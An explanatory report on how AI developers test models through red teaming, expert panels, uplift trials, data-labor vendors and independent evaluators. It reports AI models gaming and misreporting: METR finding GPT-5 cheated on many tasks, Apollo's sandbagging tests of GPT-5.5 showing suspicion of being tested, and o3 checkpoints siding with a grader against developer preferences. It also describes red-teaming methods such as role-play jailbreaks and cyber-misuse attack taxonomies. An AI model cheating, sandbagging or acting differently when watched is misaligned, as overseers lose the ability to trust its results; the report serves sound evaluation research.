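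As models improve, testers also need more time for each finding because the protections are harder to get past. Judging answers takes more skill as well, which affects automated tests because a grader needs correct examples to learn from or be checked against. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI still had specialists in biology and cybersecurity validate the examples it used to test its misuse monitor.

Red teaming also creates information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. A jailbreak known only to its finder becomes much more dangerous if it leaks before the developer fixes it. Ahmad and colleagues call for strict access rules, control of information and responsible disclosure. The tests need the same care because a set of successful prompts is also a collection of working attacks, and generating variations adds to it. Keeping the prompts secret reduces that risk but prevents outsiders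 from repeating the test.

This hazard has probably grown since 2024 because testers now see more of the defenses. The private organizations that tested GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse and see the classifiers' labels in real time. The UK institute also had the exact wording of the policies. This access helped the testers find weaknesses faster than an ordinary attacker could, but a leak would now reveal how the safeguards work as well as how to beat them. In its account of the private organizations' work on Astra two months later, OpenAI mentions feedback on blocking decisions but not access to the monitor's reasoning. It may have shared less with them, or only described the access in less detail.

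## How do paid expert panels judge what a model can do?

An expert panel gives the developer an opinion of what a model can do, rather than the list of faults that a red-teaming campaign produces. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks from their own field with the model and fill in a survey about how much it helped. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors payment, either directly or in credits for using its models, and that some decline it.

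OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes both methods applied to the same product, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. Sixteen members of the Red Teaming Network, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, attacked the product with its safeguards on. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Seven other specialists received a helpful-only version and rated what it could do.

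### The biology panels

The seven specialists had professional and academic backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity. Each spent 3 to 5 hours testing ChatGPT Agent, for a total of 21 to 35 hours. Some of their tasks required the model to act, such as operating biological design software or downloading genomes, while others required knowledge, such as finding a laboratory protocol or explaining why an experiment had failed. In the survey, the experts scored how well the model completed the tasks, gave a general assessment, judged how much it would help users at various levels and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

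The experts rated the model's success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated it about as good as a specialist on knowledge tasks, but it did worse when it had to act, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. They thought graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields would gain the most, since they already have the laboratory experience and judgment that a beginner would still lack. The model also got details wrong in ways that could make someone with some experience waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

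An average of seven people's scores is sensitive to each one. If one expert had given a 4 instead of an 8, the average would have dropped by almost 0.6. The experts also chose which tasks to attempt, so a 7 from one of them may reflect harder tasks than a 9 from another.

OpenAI's other tests only partly support the rating. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT Agent scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts. The panel's "specialist level" rating may therefore be fair for some kinds of question and generous for others, but readers can't tell which from a single average.

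The ratings seem to have had a limited effect on the release, and a low score from the panel would probably not have changed the outcome. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology, a category that requires extra safeguards but doesn't block a launch. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but based that classification on small improvements over earlier models that were already close to the threshold. The panel was one of seven kinds of biological evaluation that OpenAI listed.

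For GPT-5, OpenAI's specialists again used a helpful-only model. They compared how useful it would likely be to a novice and to an expert like themselves, and noted where it gave step-by-step help and where it only summarized. OpenAI counted this exercise toward its deployment assessment, but its overview of external testing doesn't give the panel's size or scores. OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology.

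### What a trial measures and an expert has to guess

Novice uplift is the success rate of novices who have the model minus the success rate of similar novices who don't. Suppose researchers recruit 200 novices and randomly assign half of them to use a model. With the model, 30 out of 100 complete the task. In the other group, which has only the internet, 20 out of 100 do. The uplift is 10 percentage points, and the success rate with the model is 1.5 times the rate without it.

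The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from +4 to +16 points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more capable to begin with. A search engine already teaches people a good deal, so the trial needs an internet-only group to measure what the model adds.

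An expert who rates novice uplift has to estimate how often novices would succeed with and without the model, without observing either rate. The expert may see the model explain a procedure correctly and conclude that it would raise novices' success rate from 20% to 60%. But the expert probably asked in precise technical terms and would have noticed a wrong answer, while a novice may do neither. Experts can also forget how hard a task was when they first learned it, or assume that a manual skill takes years when many beginners pick it up in weeks.

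OpenAI also ran a controlled test of whether ChatGPT Agent helped novices. Members of the Red Teaming Network without biosafety backgrounds first tried out the method. A vendor then organized contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering fields other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary internet resources and one with ChatGPT Agent as well. The average score on the toxin abrin was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it, and on anthrax 36.9% with it and 37.8% without.

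The uplift was about 6 points for abrin (±9) and −1 point for anthrax (±12), combining the published margins of error and treating the groups as independent. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. The contractors also used the product with its safeguards on, while the seven experts used the helpful-only version. The quizzes are therefore evidence about what a novice could get from the released product, and they don't contradict the panel's view of the underlying model.

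### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best test of whether AI helps novices with physical biology is a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

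The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

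Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the smaller steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with a slight handicap, no effect or a substantial benefit.

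The trial also allows a rare check on expert opinion. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a gain of 15 percentage points. The observed difference was slightly negative, and its 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 points excludes the predicted gain. The prediction also implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The trial can't rule out that ratio, because so few people finished that the interval extends to 2.62. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to underestimate how hard the work would be with AI.

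Participants' impressions were also unreliable. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

A later study of the transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), suggests why so many people failed. It examined a step in which participants chose DNA fragments to join together. The trial's records showed that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the correct ones, but many also asked for several wrong fragments. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used an incorrect combination in their last attempt. Another four chose the right fragments but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

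Much of the failure therefore came before any test of manual skill, when participants relied on models that often gave bad advice. A specialist on a panel would be more likely to catch the bad advice and ask again, and might then rate the model as helpful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 result is probably a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

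The trial also shows why developers keep using panels. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total, compared with at most 35 hours for the ChatGPT Agent panel. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session and after newer models had replaced the ones in the study. A panel can report before a launch, and its members can ask about dangerous work that no ethics board would let novices attempt.

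### Uplift on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks than on hands-on ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

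This result comes from a small number of people. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and no AI over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each. Still, an effect of this size would be hard to explain by chance alone.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did. This is a problem for any panel that infers uplift from the quality of a model's answers, because a novice can ask the wrong question or discard a correct reply. The gap also suggests that uplift could grow even if the models don't improve, as people learn to use them better or defer to them more.

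Developers' own trials tend to be smaller. Anthropic hired participants through the contracting companies SepalAI and Mercor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. With groups this small, one unusually weak plan in the internet-only group could raise both ratios considerably.

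A trial can also compare a new model with an existing one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the US developer Reflection, describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The trial found no statistically significant difference, and Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because no group worked without a model. It can only suggest whether Beam helps much more than Kimi K3 does, and a sample of 20 people gives weak evidence even for that.

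### How much weight a small panel can bear

Expert ratings still matter a great deal in some release decisions. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to assess its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, and their median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the results. Anthropic calls this expert red teaming, but it is closer to probing because the experts were rating the model's ability.

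Anthropic concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that this conclusion rested mostly on human evaluations. These may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Experts can answer that question better than they can predict what a novice would do, because they know from their own work where specialists get stuck. But an error also has different consequences. OpenAI's panel contributed to a decision to add safeguards despite uncertain evidence, but if Anthropic's experts missed an ability, the company could release a model with protections designed for a weaker one. Three people can't cover much of chemistry, so their failure to find a dangerous ability is weak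 evidence that the model lacks it.

### Physicians and other professionals

Developers also use panels to judge whether a model's answers in ordinary use are good enough for a patient or a client. These panels can be much larger, partly because their members don't need access to a helpful-only model. OpenAI published the results of three such projects in 2025.

| Project | Panel | What the panel produced | Agreement |
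|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries | 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 health conversations | Automated grader against physicians: 0.71, where 1 is perfect |
| Mental-health review by the Global Physician Network | More than 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300 | Ideal answers, and ratings of more than 1,800 model responses | Clinicians with one another: 71–77% |
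| GDPval | Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average | 1,320 work tasks, 220 of them public | Human graders with one another: 71%; automated grader with humans: 66% |

For HealthBench, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion. In a conversation about chest pain, for example, an answer might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for inventing a dose. GPT-4.1 then checked answers against the criteria. The agreement score in the table is a macro F1, which combines how well the grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it misses. OpenAI found that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using the grader, but the physicians' disagreements limit how precise the test can be.

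The Global Physician Network advises OpenAI on mental health. In October 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists from the network compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, including ones about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the newer model, depending on the topic.

Whether 71–77% agreement is good depends on how often clinicians approve of an answer. If they approve of half, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 74%, the middle of the range, would be a clear improvement. If they approve of 80%, random guesses in the same proportions would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only slightly better. The published range alone doesn't show which case is closer. Some disagreement is legitimate, because two competent clinicians may differ over when to urge someone to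 seek help. A grader trained on the majority view would then mark down a defensible answer.

GDPval tests models on paid work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Professionals based the tasks on their own jobs and produced a finished piece of work for each. Other people in the same occupation compared each piece with a model's version without knowing which was which. An average task took an expert about 7 hours, so completing all 1,320 once would take about 9,200 hours, or five person-years, not counting review or grading. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, too few to judge with much confidence whether a model can do a particular job.

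When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, and graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%. Averaging many comparisons reduces the effect of random disagreement between graders but doesn't remove preferences they share. Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Graders who liked polished documents could therefore have favored Opus 4.1 for reasons a client might care less about. The tasks also came with full instructions and files, so they left out much of the work of finding out what a client wants.

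As models improve, expert panels may lose the ability to write better answers than the models do. OpenAI asked HealthBench physicians to improve on its models' answers. They succeeded with answers from its September 2024 models, but when they started from answers by its April 2025 models, their versions scored no higher on average. The physicians could still have caught a dangerous mistake in an individual answer, but their rewrites no longer gave OpenAI a generally higher standard for measuring its models.

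## What evaluation work goes to data-labor vendors?

Mercor, which helped Anthropic find participants for its uplift trials, is one of the best-known data-labor vendors, along with Scale AI and Surge AI. Most of these vendors' work produces material for training models, but they also supply people to test models, and a single conversation can be used for both.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's early red teaming used crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 of them in the US, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. They made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, which came in three sizes and four versions. One version was a plain language model. Another had a long prompt with examples of helpful and harmless conversation. A third wrote 16 answers each time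 and showed only the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful. The last was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model toward answers that people prefer.

The crowdworkers chose their own topics. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. The version that filtered its answers was the hardest to attack, though often because it was evasive. The long prompt made no clear difference. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other versions showed no such trend.

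The RLHF result is less certain than it looks because it depends on the automatic scorer. The crowdworkers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. Anthropic trained the scorer on the crowdworkers' choices, then trained the RLHF models to score well on it, so those models should do well on that measure by design, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge.

People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 sampled conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings with the attacker's. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is scaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 for success versus failure. Leaving out the attacker raised the second figure to 0.55. If raters called 35% of attacks successful, about as often as the attackers did, two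 of them would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agreed about 77% of the time and labeled nearly a quarter of conversations differently.

The crowd's coverage was uneven too. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. Some crowdworkers reused a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another, which let them finish tasks faster. Others asked how to make bombs or drugs, but Anthropic didn't know whether these workers could tell a working recipe from a false one. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code. In informal testing, Anthropic's staff also found that the RLHF model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malicious character, a method missing from the crowd's attacks. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that specialist organizations could supply the missing expertise.

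### Contractors with credentials

Vendors have since recruited more qualified people. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI started with contractors who labeled text and images, then gradually added better-paid ones with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiter that matched engineers abroad with technology companies. It changed course after many AI developers asked it to find professionals who could produce training data, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers.

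A Mercor spokesperson said the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the US (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). That is more than 90 times the number in Anthropic's study. By October 2026, Mercor was reporting that about 30,000 people worked on its platform each week.

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), gives a much larger number in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which describes more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid" to train AI. Mercor earned $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 and pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a report by The Information relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Split among five million people, that would be about $80 each for six months, so they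 can't all be regular workers. The figure more likely counts everyone who has signed up.

None of these totals measures safety testing. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that period came from companies that build general-purpose models, but this figure doesn't separate training from evaluation. Most descriptions suggest the work is training. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, calls the company a provider of training data, and Foody describes the experts' job the same way. Counting all 30,000 contractors as evaluators would greatly overstate the amount of testing.

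### From specification to delivery

A vendor project starts with the developer's specification of what the contractors should produce and how to judge it. The vendor then looks for suitable people. At Mercor, applicants submit a form and take an interview with an AI system, and staff review the result. The Chinese feature follows one contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, who also had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

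Katya joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question and then a detailed list of what made the answer good. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it afterwards. Managers called the developer only "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model it was or what the project was for. This secrecy protects the developer's plans but makes it harder for contractors to use their own judgment. If they don't know whether a chatbot is for doctors or teenagers, they can only follow the instructions, so any gap in the instructions will probably appear in the results.

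Safety testing also needs a taxonomy, an organized list of the failures to look for. Ganguli and colleagues drew up a list of 20 topics after collecting their attacks, but reviewers still often had to choose "Other". Scale AI writes its list first, according to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). That list covers eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. Scale also advises clients to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts.

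Its graders give each conversation two scores. The first rates what the user asked for, judged from the prompt alone because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The second rates how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working attack code, for example, brings the user closer than an explanation of the attack does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only needs a target.

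The two scores together determine severity, which is P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). If a model writes a working scanner, Scale treats it as a medium finding when the user wants to check their own code and a critical one when the user has named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so an attacker can't hide a dangerous request by splitting it into harmless-looking parts. They also discount cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester.

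These rules address a likely cause of the disagreement in Anthropic's study, where each person decided what "harmful" meant. But applying them requires graders who can tell whether code would work, and involves more decisions that graders could disagree on. Clearer rules should improve agreement, but measuring by how much would require comparing graders' answers.

OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Projects this large need people to check the work, so some contractors review others' submissions and write feedback. Vendors can then deliver the finished prompts, answers and grades to the developer.

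Some contractors work much more closely with the developer. In the advertisement *LLM Red Team Specialist*, Mercor seeks people to work alongside an AI lab's researchers, finding weaknesses in frontier models and turning them into benchmark tasks. Each task takes one to two days, and applicants need a graduate degree in science or engineering, or equivalent experience. Hires would work about 35 hours a week as employees of Cincinnatus LLC, a staffing company that may place them in the lab's "extended workforce", outside its permanent headcount.

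### Scale's results on cyber misuse

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. A language model graded the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1%.

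Chance alone can't explain a gap this large. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, the margin of error on the 44% figure is about 2 percentage points. The choice of prompts and the reliability of the judge matter more than sampling error. Each prompt was a single request, but Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, with security experts judging what they build. The published percentages come from a simpler test than the one Scale recommends. A model that refused a single dangerous request might still help if an attacker spread the work over a long coding session.

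A low violation rate also doesn't show that a model is useful to people who defend computer systems, since a model that refused all 1,849 prompts would score 0%. Scale tries to catch this by writing one topic in four ways and checking whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This check is important because most people who ask for security help are developers, students or defenders.

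Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so its article is partly an advertisement, and the company gains from publishing a test in which some models do badly. The method is still worth taking seriously because its scoring rules are specific enough for another group to try.

### One failure, several uses

If a contractor gets a medical chatbot to make up a dose for a child, the developer can turn that failure into at least three products.

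| Product | What it contains | How the developer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | The prompt and a rule for what counts as failure | Run it on each new model |
| Training example | The prompt with a better answer, or two answers with the worse one marked | Train the model to prefer the better answer |
| Grading rubric | A list of what an answer should include and avoid | Score a test, or reward good answers during training |

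Rubrics are the hardest work to classify as evaluation or training, because the contractor may do identical work for both. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as a financial analysis or an advertisement, which a computer can't check as simply as it can check whether a program runs. Experts write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench. The resulting score can measure how well a model did on a benchmark or serve as the reward that changes the model in reinforcement learning.

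Anthropic's 2022 study already combined these uses. The researchers collected 17,739 attacks, almost half of the total, on one version of the largest model to get training data for their harm scorer. They then used the scorer both to build safer models and to measure them. Human graders can also end up training systems that replace them. In 2025, GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, seemed to be using people's ratings to train a system to rate answers automatically, according to internal documents that WIRED saw and Slashdot quoted.

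Training a model on test items it failed is efficient, but it can make the test less reliable. If a model fails 60 of 100 items and the developer trains it on 20 of those, its score could rise from 40% to 60% even if it learned nothing else. Developers therefore need to keep some items out of training. This is harder when the same vendor produces both training and test items, because items with different wording can still have the same author, use the same rubric and rely on the same trick.

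Mercor publishes a benchmark called APEX, which uses expert-written tasks and rubrics that its contractors help create, and it also sells training. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* describes a September 2026 guide in which Mercor reported that specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5. The model's success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, equivalent to about 54 more tasks completed at the first attempt. This is better evidence than a score on the training tasks, but it would be more convincing if the improvement also appeared on tasks from a company with no commercial interest in the result.

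Some vendors in China exploit the overlap. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the country's data trade, describes companies that create a difficult benchmark and then sell model developers training packs from the same source. Vendors also reword test questions so that developers can train on them. When developers train on this material, their models score higher partly because of the data they bought.

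The same investigation describes orders that pass through several layers of subcontractors, after which only the first 5% of a batch is careful work and the rest is filler. Buyers respond by training a model with and without each vendor's data and blacklisting vendors whose data doesn't help. Test items are harder to check this way, because a model's failure on a faulty question can look like a lack of ability until someone reads the answer.

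### Contractors who use AI

Some vendors' contractors use chatbots for work that is supposed to supply human judgment. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, two of them through Mercor. One said companies dismissed people for using AI "all the time". Another admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes people from a project when it confirms a violation.

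The number of dismissals is unknown, and a count would miss everyone who avoided detection. OpenAI's reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, unusual punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions describe AI-detection software as unreliable and forbid its use, telling reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead. Reviewers are also told not to explain their suspicions, because contractors could use the explanation to hide better. This secrecy may help catch cheating, but it also makes it harder for an honest contractor to answer a mistaken accusation.

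Contractors' use of AI can be especially damaging in evaluation. AI-written training data may teach a model another model's habits, but a contractor who uses ChatGPT to grade ChatGPT's answers produces something close to self-grading, which the developer records as a human check. Measuring agreement between graders would not reveal the problem, because several people using the same chatbot could agree closely.

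Some contractors don't try, or try to do harm. Another person, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. This person doubted it made much difference with hundreds of others rating the same material, but the effect depends on how many people grade each item. If three graders vote and each picks the better answer 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If one of the three chooses at random, this falls to 80%, no better than a single careful grader. If that grader instead picks whichever answer they think is worse, it falls to about 70%. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing in items with known answers, although contractors may learn to recognize them.

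### Vendors that serve rivals

A vendor that works for several developers learns what each wants its next model to do. When Meta, which develops its own models, took a stake in Scale in 2025, other developers had an obvious reason to worry about sharing their plans with Scale. OpenAI phased out its remaining work with Scale after the deal and relied more on other suppliers, including Mercor. But it had begun cutting back months earlier, so the deal can't explain its decision to do so.

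Moving to Mercor didn't remove the problem, because Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Foody presents the company's breadth as an advantage. AI labs and other businesses use the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and he writes, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." A vendor can apply general lessons without passing on a client's secrets, but an expert who has spent a month looking for one model's weaknesses will probably remember them when testing its competitor.

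Shared suppliers can also distort comparisons between models. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, reported in November 2026 that vendors may adapt or reuse their training environments, simulated workplaces that give a model tasks and feedback. Forbes described standard datasets that vendors can offer to more than one buyer. If one developer has bought tasks similar to those in a benchmark and another hasn't, the difference between their models' scores partly reflects that purchase.

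The clients include Chinese developers. EconoTimes cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labeling companies. The estimate is based on what executives at Tencent and ByteDance told two entrepreneurs. China accounted for only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). If both figures are right, Mercor receives less than a tenth of that spending.

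Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Scale and Micro1, both competitors of Mercor, have attacked it over these sales. Mercor's chief executive denied helping clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics would gain if Mercor lost customers, so their accusations need independent evidence.

### Breaches and borrowed access

Attackers can also reach a developer's secrets through its vendors. In March 2026, hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool that connects software to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it had taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to Nolan, the samples the group published appeared to include workplace messages, internal support records and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

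The breach may also have exposed how leading developers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta had not resumed the work by July. A competitor could learn from stolen instructions and rubrics what a developer is trying to improve. If the documents came from a safety project, an attacker could also learn which weaknesses the developer already knows about.

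A few weeks later, a small group in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Information from the Mercor breach helped them work out where to find the model. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and kept using it, though not for cyberattacks.

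The group combined two modest leaks, the contractor's login and the model's location, either of which might have been of little use alone. Developers can reduce this risk by giving each contractor access to one model for a short time and watching for unusual use, but each added restriction can slow legitimate testing. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, but access to that environment still let outsiders use a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public.

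## What do testing firms and independent evaluators contribute?

When a developer hires contractors through a vendor, the developer writes the instructions and interprets the prompts and grades that come back. A testing firm or independent evaluator does both jobs itself and gives the developer a conclusion with supporting evidence.

An outside team has often built its tests before a developer contacts it, and can spread their cost over many models. METR uses one set of tasks, one scoring method and a few standard harnesses to estimate how long a task each model can complete. When METR enlarged the task set and changed its testing software, it retested models under the new setup, according to OpenAI. A developer would struggle to compare models this way itself, because competitors are unlikely to lend it their unreleased models.

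METR also evaluates models without their developers' help. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluations from March 2023 to early April 2025. Seven were partnerships with developers, and the other two covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that was not involved. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and tokens from developers.

### Testing GPT-5 and later models

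Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, outside groups tested how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and some of its own results and, where necessary, agreed not to retain their data. The biology and cybersecurity groups tried the model with and without safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

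METR wanted to know whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better successor, might cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. Any conclusion would be worthless if the model had hidden its abilities, so METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but had cheated on many tasks. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR has to trust those answers, because outsiders can run their own tasks but can't easily check how a developer trained its model.

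METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by letting a model copy itself and operate beyond human control. It later applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that this model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. An estimate this imprecise can still help to show that a model is far from a dangerous level, but it can't settle which of two similar models is better. METR's conclusion also relied on there being no changes to the model's design, training incentives or available tools that would matter for these risks.

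The outside biology tests of GPT-5 included the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Irregular assessed the model's cyber abilities and published a report after OpenAI reviewed it. OpenAI's overview of this testing names both groups but gives no scores. Even a high virology score would not establish whether a novice could use the knowledge, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed for models of the same period.

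An outside evaluator can also give reasons to doubt a reassuring result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered everything correctly on two versions of the test and scored 99.6% on a third. But OpenAI reports that when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. A model that suspects this may behave better than usual, which makes the high scores weaker evidence of honesty.

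Testing only the finished model can also miss changes in its behavior during training. In July 2026, Apollo Research published tests on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. According to a digest by MINT Research, in one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. One scenario can't show how common such changes are, but testing only the late checkpoint would have missed the increase. The need to catch such changes is part of the case for embedded assessments, in which Apollo wants outside staff to have the same access as employees.

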